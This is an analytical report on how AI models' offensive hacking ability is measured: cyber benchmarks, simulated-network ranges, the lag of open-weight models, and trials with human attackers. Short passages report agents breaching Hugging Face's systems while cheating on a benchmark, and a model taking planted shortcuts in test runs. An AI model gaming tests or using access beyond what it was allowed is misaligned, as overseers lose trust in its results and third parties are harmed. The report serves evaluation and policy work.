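The CyberGym score rose 32 points in the five months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, a gain of 1.55 in log-odds, or about 0.31 a month. Spending more on a single model had as large an effect. When Anthropic removed the $2 limit and gave Sonnet 4.5 thirty attempts at each task, its score rose from 28.9% to 66.7%, a gain of 1.6 in log-odds. Thirty attempts at one task cost about $45, which is little for a serious attacker or a company checking its own code. Comparing a single-attempt score with a thirty-attempt score would therefore overstate progress by about five months.

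The highest achievable score on CyberGym is below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects the limit is lower still. The instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, and Anthropic reports that frontier models cause some crash in at least 95% of tasks. Epoch AI therefore considers the benchmark essentially saturated, even though the best score in the table is 83%. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects and covers finding a flaw, demonstrating it and writing the fix.

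### ExploitBench

Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets between the two. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with V8's normal defences switched on. The model receives a description of the flaw and the fix. The benchmark grades the model's progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

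In May 2026 Lee and Brumley tested nine models, giving each three runs per flaw of up to 300 turns and counting the best result. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the other eight models, all publicly available, reached it in this main test, although GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when run inside OpenAI's own coding tool. A pass-or-fail version of the main test would have given all eight a zero, but the intermediate steps show large differences between them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got about halfway up on 16 flaws, reaching the stage where a flaw gives some control inside the browser engine, while three of the models never got that far.

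The effect of the scaffold varied by model. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders during the runs, GPT-5.5 reached that middle stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. No standard correction would therefore make scores from different scaffolds comparable.

A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported benchmark scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41, because 78.5% of 41 is not a whole number. The score must be some kind of average, perhaps one that includes partial credit for the lower steps.

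It is also unclear how many months the improvement took. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident involving that model, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, between six weeks and five months after Sol. The 21.5-point gain therefore works out to between 4 and 14 points a month. These rates may understate the improvement, since Astra got the highest possible score.

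### One new model, several rates of progress

By July 2026, testers were replacing the older benchmarks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) names three companies developing new ones, including Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic.

In September Irregular published a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the model may have to discover a new one. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model has to carry out a whole operation and recover from its own mistakes. The Atomic suite has 22 shorter tasks, some about evading detection. The percentages come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the last column is calculated from them.

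| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 2.35 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 0.89 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 1.14 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| FrontierCyber, all | 15% | 38% | 23 | 1.24 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 1.36 |
| Atomic suite, evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 | 0.04 |

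The new model did far better on Easy challenges, moderately better on Medium and Hard ones, and almost no better on evasion. So the overall rise from 15% to 38% depends on how many challenges of each kind Irregular included, and a benchmark with more Easy challenges would have shown faster progress between the same two models.

The Elite challenges are an example of the floor effect. Astra and Sol both scored zero on them, so the scores don't show whether Astra came any closer than Sol to solving them.

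The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and neither model's results follow them closely. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. One possible reason is that some targets have no flaw a model could exploit to achieve the objective, so the highest possible score would be below 100% and would differ between difficulty levels.

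On CyScenarioBench, the apparent gain also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable on this benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, 36.7%, so Sol's 27% was not the best score before Astra. From Mythos 5 to Astra, the best score rose by 0.91 in log-odds in about three months, a third less than the gain measured from Sol. That is still about 0.3 a month, close to the rate on CyberGym.

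### Measuring progress in dollars

In late 2025, Anthropic tested models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The test set, SCONE-bench, has 405 Ethereum contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models attacked simulated copies, so no real money moved. Anthropic mainly measured how much money a model could have taken, and estimated how long that amount took to double.

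This doubling time tracks the money held in the contracts a model exploits, so it measures something quite different from the doubling times for task length. Suppose one model exploits 40 contracts that hold $10,000 each, for a total of $400,000. A second model exploits the same 40 and one more that holds $4 million. The total has grown 11-fold, or about 3.5 doublings, because of one extra success. If the second model had instead exploited 20 more $10,000 contracts, the total would have grown by half, or about 0.6 of a doubling, even though the improvement in skill would probably have been greater.

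The doubling time in dollars therefore depends heavily on how the money is spread over the contracts, which has little to do with how hard they are to exploit. A contract that takes an expert ten minutes to break may hold more than one that takes a week. The doubling time also depends on what the currency was worth. Converting it into a doubling time in hours requires knowing how money and difficulty are related in that set of contracts.

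A dollar figure still indicates how much criminals could gain, which matters more to them than the number of contracts exploited. But Epoch AI used the percentage of contracts exploited for its combined index of security benchmarks. That measure has also reached its maximum, since Mythos Preview exploited every contract Anthropic tested it on.

### Contamination

Old vulnerabilities and competition puzzles are public, often with their solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. This was a minor concern for Cybench's first results, because nearly all the successes were on tasks published after the models' training data ended. The training data of models from 2026 ends after those tasks were published, so the concern is greater for them.

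Wang and colleagues looked for contamination in CyberGym by comparing each model's success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older vulnerabilities and 12.5% of the newer ones, and none of the four models tested showed a statistically significant difference. The test was not very sensitive, though. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% on the older vulnerabilities to 5.6% on the newer ones, but this relative drop of over 40% was not significant because there were only 142 newer vulnerabilities. The test also doesn't work for recent models trained on data from after April 2025, because CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from that month.

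OpenAI had the same worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new internal version of the benchmark with 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and Sol scored 5.5%.

Contamination explains at most part of the drop from 100% to 39%. Experts knew or strongly suspected that the original flaws could be fully exploited, but OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may not be fully exploitable. The new score also counts only complete success. Astra still leads Sol on the new set, so its advantage doesn't depend on old, well-documented flaws.

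Previously unknown flaws are even better evidence, since no training data can contain them. Astra found and used two while working on OpenAI's new set, and several more in Irregular's tests. These discoveries show that memory doesn't fully explain the high scores, but not how many points memory added to any score.

### Choice of tasks, and developers testing their own models

Each benchmark covers only a small part of security work. CyberGym is limited to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and ExploitBench to one component of one browser. Memory errors are easy to grade automatically because the program crashes, which makes them well suited to both benchmarks and training. Progress may be slower on work without such a clear signal. Evasion could be an example, since Irregular found almost no change there between Sol and Astra.

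The usual reply is that scores have risen on many benchmarks with different tasks and authors. That makes it unlikely that the general improvement results from one odd selection of tasks. It is weaker evidence about the speed of improvement, which varies widely between sets of challenges, even in Irregular's own results.

Another difficulty is that most of the recent scores come from the companies that sell the models, which choose the settings and decide which results to publish. OpenAI's comparison on the new V8 flaws shows how much a setting can matter. According to a footnote, Sol's 5.5% was partly a result of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's odds of success were 11 times Sol's based on the score in the main table, but only about 5 times Sol's based on the score in the footnote.

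Developers also have a legitimate advantage as testers, because they know how to get the best performance from their models and can switch off safeguards that would block the test. Outsiders can easily underestimate a model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini solved only a few per cent of the tasks, partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. Independent testing would help, but testers' access to models is limited. Irregular ran its comparison with OpenAI, and Lee and Brumley could include Mythos Preview only under an agreement with Anthropic. Lee and Brumley published their code, so others can check the results for the public models.

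Models can also cheat on benchmarks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities. OpenAI later built a test with tempting shortcuts around very hard tasks from ExploitGym. Without its safeguards, Sol went for the shortcuts in about half of the runs, and Astra never did. Lee and Brumley tried to prevent cheating on ExploitBench by generating new secret values for every check, so a model can't pass by copying an answer or printing that it has succeeded.

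## Attacks on simulated company networks

Benchmarks such as CyberGym test a model on one flaw at a time. On a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model has to work out which machines exist, break into one and use what it finds there to reach the next. AISI has tested successive models on the same range, so its results show how quickly models have improved at carrying out a whole attack as well as its individual steps.

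### Steps, solves and tokens

AISI's main range until mid-2026 was The Last Ones. Its 32 steps span four subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and the builders arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain that leads to the target.

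In a set of 32 separate puzzles, a model that fails the fifth can still solve the other 31. On a range, a model that can't get past the fifth step gets no further. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p and has no second chance. Its probability of finishing the whole attack is then

p^32

The chance of completing a full attack is 3% if each step has a 90% chance of success, 27% if each has a 96% chance and 52% if each has a 98% chance. This calculation is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again. But it shows why full attacks can go from rare to common after a small improvement in reliability.

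AISI usually gives each model ten runs and reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of full solves. The average can hide large differences between runs. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. The three finished runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's 220 steps, so its other seven averaged fewer than 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three full solves.

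The third quantity is the number of tokens spent. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of completed steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of steps by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs money to spend more tokens, but no extra skill. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

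With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the NCSC described this in March 2026 as nearly six times as many steps in eighteen months. Extrapolating a doubling time from this rise would be a mistake, because two more doublings from 9.8 would exceed the total of 32 steps.

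At that point no public model had finished the range. The NCSC noted that the models' performance dropped sharply in reverse engineering and when managing several processes at once. It also found their activity noisy and fairly easy to detect.

### The first full solves

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and the results changed quickly after that.

| AISI's report | Model | Range | Full solves |
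|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| First report on GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |

AISI attributes Mythos Preview's better results in May to the newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. GPT-5.5's result also changed, from the 2 successes in 10 runs that gentic.news reported to 3 in 10, but AISI doesn't explain why. It may have repeated the runs or let one continue for longer. The change is almost no evidence about the model's ability, because two and three are the two most likely results from ten runs if GPT-5.5 succeeds a quarter of the time.

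Even the rise from 3 to 6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two versions that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more solves in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Its attack has only 7 steps, yet models solved it later than the 32-step range, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a range is.

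By the summer, The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had solved it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) The Decoder reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing it on average.

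The Last Ones also made attacks easier by having no defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. RAND warned that models might soon saturate ranges made up of passive, vulnerable machines, and called for tests with active defenders. AISI had already begun building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps built it with AISI and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The designers used threat modelling, working out in advance what attackers were likely to try and defending against it. Designing, building and securing the network took five months.

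The main difference from The Last Ones is that the builders planted no route to the target. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path on its own. A network without a planted route might have no route at all, so if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure.

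AISI tested three OpenAI models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Many headlines used these figures, but the typical run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

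GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only a 5% chance of solving it twelve times out of twelve. But because every run used the same network, the results don't show how often the model would succeed on others of similar difficulty.

Both Astra models solved every completed run, so they have to be compared on time and cost instead of success rate. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and about two months later its successor needed little more than a third of the time. Both cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Measures like these can still show progress once models solve a range every time, provided AISI keeps the set-up the same.

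According to Thesis9, both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, whereas earlier models had applied known techniques. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. It also judged that the results support OpenAI's decision to place the models at "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale for cyber risk. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

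### A jump from none to all

On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved nothing, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved everything it completed. Other tests show a much smaller difference between the two. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100%. Sol almost completed The Last Ones on average but failed on Zero Energy, which confirms that Zero Energy is much harder.

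The change may have been abrupt because every run on Zero Energy poses the same problem. If the attack depends on one or two difficult discoveries, a model that can make them will succeed nearly every time, and a slightly weaker model will always fail. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The step from no solves to a perfect record could therefore reflect a moderate improvement in general ability that was enough to make those discoveries.

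The two ranges can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. The first solve of The Last Ones came about five months before the release of a model that could solve Zero Energy, but AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. Some news coverage compared the five hours of the fastest run with the five months it took to build the network. Thesis9 points out that building a network is a different task from breaking into one. The relevant comparison would be with human attackers on the same network.

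### What the builders expected

AISI meant Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". He gave no date, but his remark is informative because AISI knew both the network and the record of earlier models.

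AISI may have underestimated how quickly models would improve, or overestimated how secure the network was. Builders who plant an attack route know what the attacker has to do, so they have a good idea of how hard the attack is. Without a planted route, they have to guess which flaws they have missed. The surprise at the result therefore doesn't reliably show how far AI progress exceeded expectations.

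Zero Energy took five months to build. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models could complete would roughly double in that time, so a range well beyond the best models when work began could be solvable by the time it was ready. Neither Mythos 5, released in June, nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved Zero Energy, so if AISI had finished it in June, it would probably have remained unsolved for about three months.

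Other evidence suggests that AISI expected slower progress. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no sign of the acceleration slowing.

### How the test conditions affect the conclusion

AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI told reporters that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Zero Energy didn't test whether these safeguards work.

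The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. A model whose activity is easy to detect can succeed under those conditions and fail at a company that notices it. GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress on Irregular's evasion tasks is a reason for caution. The typical run also took 15 hours or more, which would give an alert team time to react. The result supports the claim that the models can find a way through a well-designed network, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so unnoticed or keep their access long enough to cause damage.

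The set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore shows that the models can move through a network from the inside, but not that they can break in from the internet. This limitation matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where models also start with access. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

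Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could make an attack easier, because there is less to search, or harder, because there are fewer ways in. Real employees reuse passwords and open attachments, which gives attackers some of their most common ways into a network.

These limitations mostly concern how far the result applies to real companies. AISI also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Irregular's tests do suggest some upper limit, because GPT-6 Astra carried out no successful attacks on their fully hardened targets. But "hardened" has no standard definition, so an organisation can't tell from the label whether its own network is more like AISI's simulated network or Irregular's hardened targets.

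### The open-weight lag as a second clock

The lag between open-weight and closed models is a measure of progress that doesn't require knowing how long the tasks take people. Testers run an open-weight model on a set of tasks, look for a closed frontier model that did about equally well on them, and count the months between the two release dates. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed model released that February, the lag is four months.

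The lag is also roughly how long defenders have to prepare between an ability's first appearance and its general availability without safeguards. In internal evaluations of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. In July 2026 it reported 4 to 7 months. The lower end of the newer range comes from 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a person with no security background and the hardest requiring ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. The upper end comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

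The 4-to-7-month figure mainly describes one model. The other open-weight model in the comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag there must have been more than seven months.

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has few ranges and many short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. If open-weight models are weak mainly at planning over many steps, short tasks will understate how far they lag in real attacks.

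How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the benchmark, even among short tests. In CAISI's figures, the open-weight model gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the closed Claude Opus 4 on Cybench (49.5 to 46.9) but much lower on CVE-Bench (42.2 to 66.7).

Price differences make the lag somewhat less protective. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either of the two Claude models. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro failed by chance, but not if it always got stuck at the same point.

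### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI's July results did not show whether open-weight models would soon reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first test of this was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model a week later, before the planned release of its weights.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It finished one run in ten. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the top American models. It did not reach the highest step, running code of the attacker's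 choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20.

The assessment describes the gap in scores, but earlier results on The Last Ones allow a rough conversion into months. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps with one solve, which places it between Opus 4.6 (16 steps and no solves, from February) and the first version of Mythos Preview (22 steps and three solves, from April). That implies a lag of between three and a little over five months. The estimate is very approximate because it relies on ten runs per model, but it does not exceed the lag AISI had found for GLM-5.2.

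Open-weight models can therefore be a few months behind and still score "significantly" lower, because the gap in ability depends on both the lag and how fast the best models improve. Suppose open-weight models are always five months behind. They can handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can if the time horizon doubles every five months, but only a quarter as long if it doubles every two and a half. After a jump like the one in April, open-weight models can look far behind in direct comparisons even if they are catching up as quickly as before.

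Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that the testers had disabled the safeguards on the closed models, so the assessment compared Kimi K3 with versions the public cannot use. They add that Kimi K3's overall score relies on ExploitBench alone, which makes it less certain than the scores of models tested on several benchmarks.

Moonshot AI released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the Doing Life range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved a harder version of that range once. Neither model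 solved another range, Zero Energy.

Doing Life has real-time antivirus on every machine and doesn't allow the weaker login methods, so it is closer to a sensibly run small company than The Last Ones was. Both models used the same tools and had no internet access (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

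### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap from June to October is about four months, or five counting to the release of the weights, which is the date that matters to someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July. The table lists the measurements so far. The lags for the two Kimi models are calculated from the release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
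|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 3 to 5 months |
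| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Mythos 5 | About 4 to 5 months |

The lag was probably shorter in 2026 than in 2025, but the evidence for a continuing decline is weak. The estimates of 6 to 10 months and 4 to 7 months overlap and cover different models. On the simulated networks alone, the best open-weight model lagged by almost seven months in June and four or five in October, but the October figure comes from different networks. The two models compared there solved only 3 and 2 runs, so AISI can't rule out that one of them is considerably better.

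Using Mythos 5 for the comparison may also make the lag look short. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 did only modestly better on cyber benchmarks than Mythos Preview, the April model. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges, the lag would be six or seven months, and there would be no decline.

A different problem could make the lag look too long. According to Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before it released the weights. The lag therefore reflects the released model, which may be less capable than the one the company had trained. Because anyone can train an open-weight model further, someone might be able to restore part of the lost ability. AISI tested the model without modifying it, so its results don't show how much could be restored.

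Zero Energy is a clearer test because no open-weight model has solved it, while GPT-6 Astra has solved it in every run it completed. Astra was released in September, so if open-weight models lag it by 4 to 7 months, one that can solve the range would come out between January and April 2027.

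## Trials with people, and results on real software

On benchmarks and cyber ranges, researchers set up the model and let it work on a prepared target. An attacker with little training also has to know what to ask the model and what to do with the answer, and the software people use has flaws that nobody chose for a test. There is less evidence about how much models help such attackers and how they perform on real software, and very little of it comes as a series of comparable measurements.

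### RAND's trial with novices and technical users

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI to measure how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. The trial, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), had 157 participants, some novices and others technical users. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as chatbots. The trial set three attack chains to complete, with a limit of eight hours.

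Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical users were 1.4 times as fast. The differences were generally not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference. If the two skill groups were about the same size, each comparison involved roughly 39 people with AI and 39 without. The margin of error on a difference in completion rates would then be around 20 percentage points, so even an 18-point gain could be chance. The harder chains are even less useful for measuring AI's effect, since nearly everyone failed them.

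AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

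Several things had changed. Opus 4.6 was about six months newer than the chatbots in the trial. The agent could run commands and read the results itself, while a chatbot's user had to do both. The user was now a RAND researcher, who knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise a stalled process. In at least one case, a model also built on another model's progress on the same target, which the human participants could not do.

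RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This is plausible, given how simple the prompts were, but RAND did not run a second trial with people. Novices might give up early, trigger refusals or fail to notice that the agent was stuck. The comparison shows that agents could solve the challenges by April 2026, but not what share of novices would succeed with an agent or how much of the change came from better models. To measure the effect of better models, RAND would have had to run the older models in Claude Code too.

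### Expectations before and after a live competition

Another study did use the same models both as assistants and as agents. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, held a 24-hour university competition with 17 new capture-the-flag challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. They could use an AI assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5, and answered questions about AI before and after the event.

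The participants had expected too much of AI. Their estimate of how many challenges it would solve fell by 0.47 after the competition, or about half a challenge if the figure counts challenges rather than points on an answer scale. They also trusted the assistant's answers less, and only 44% still planned to use AI for security work. They complained of flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work.

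Judging by the chat logs, part of the problem seems to have been how people used the assistant. Before the event, most said they would work with it step by step, but under time pressure the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. Participants with more experience using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little experience.

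Tang and colleagues also ran four agent programs with the same three models on the same challenges. The best of the 12 combinations, a commercial agent using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Agents had up to three attempts per challenge, and picking the best of 12 combinations afterwards makes the result look better. Still, anyone who left the event thinking the models were poor at these challenges would have greatly underestimated what they could do alone, even though participants had overestimated AI as an assistant.

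If agents can outperform most people assisted by the same models, some of the improvement RAND saw probably came from replacing the chatbot with an agent rather than from six months of progress in the models.

Other competitions confirm that the models are strong but are no better for measuring pace. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in three live events, and it finished 25th of 368 teams in the hardest. It solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes. Among the teams that solved it, the median finished almost six hours after its release, and the fastest took 25 minutes. The comparison with people therefore depends on the team chosen, since GPT-5 was about ten times faster than the median team but somewhat slower than the fastest.

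In a contest called NeuroGrid, 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose which group to enter, so the AI-assisted ones may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

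The only series covering several years is in *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, from Hack The Box, the training company that hosted NeuroGrid. The median time from the start of the company's events to a solution was 26.1 hours in 2024, 16.3 in 2025 and 13.8 in 2026. The time fell by 37% in the first year and only 15% in the second, so these figures don't show the acceleration that AISI measured. Hack The Box warns that the mix of challenges changed. The median also covers only challenges that teams solved. If AI helps teams solve harder challenges late in an event, those solutions raise the median even though the teams have improved.

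### From DARPA's contest to Big Sleep

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge comes closest to a repeated measurement on real programs. Teams built automated systems to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) compares the semifinal with the final a year later, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the numbers of code repositories and real flaws in each round.

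| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The often-quoted figure of 77% for the final is out of date. DARPA based it on 54 flaws found out of 70, then corrected the total to 63, which raises the figure to 86%. Both percentages combine the results of all seven finalists, and a single system's score could be much lower. For example, if seven systems each found a random quarter of the flaws, together they would find about 87%.

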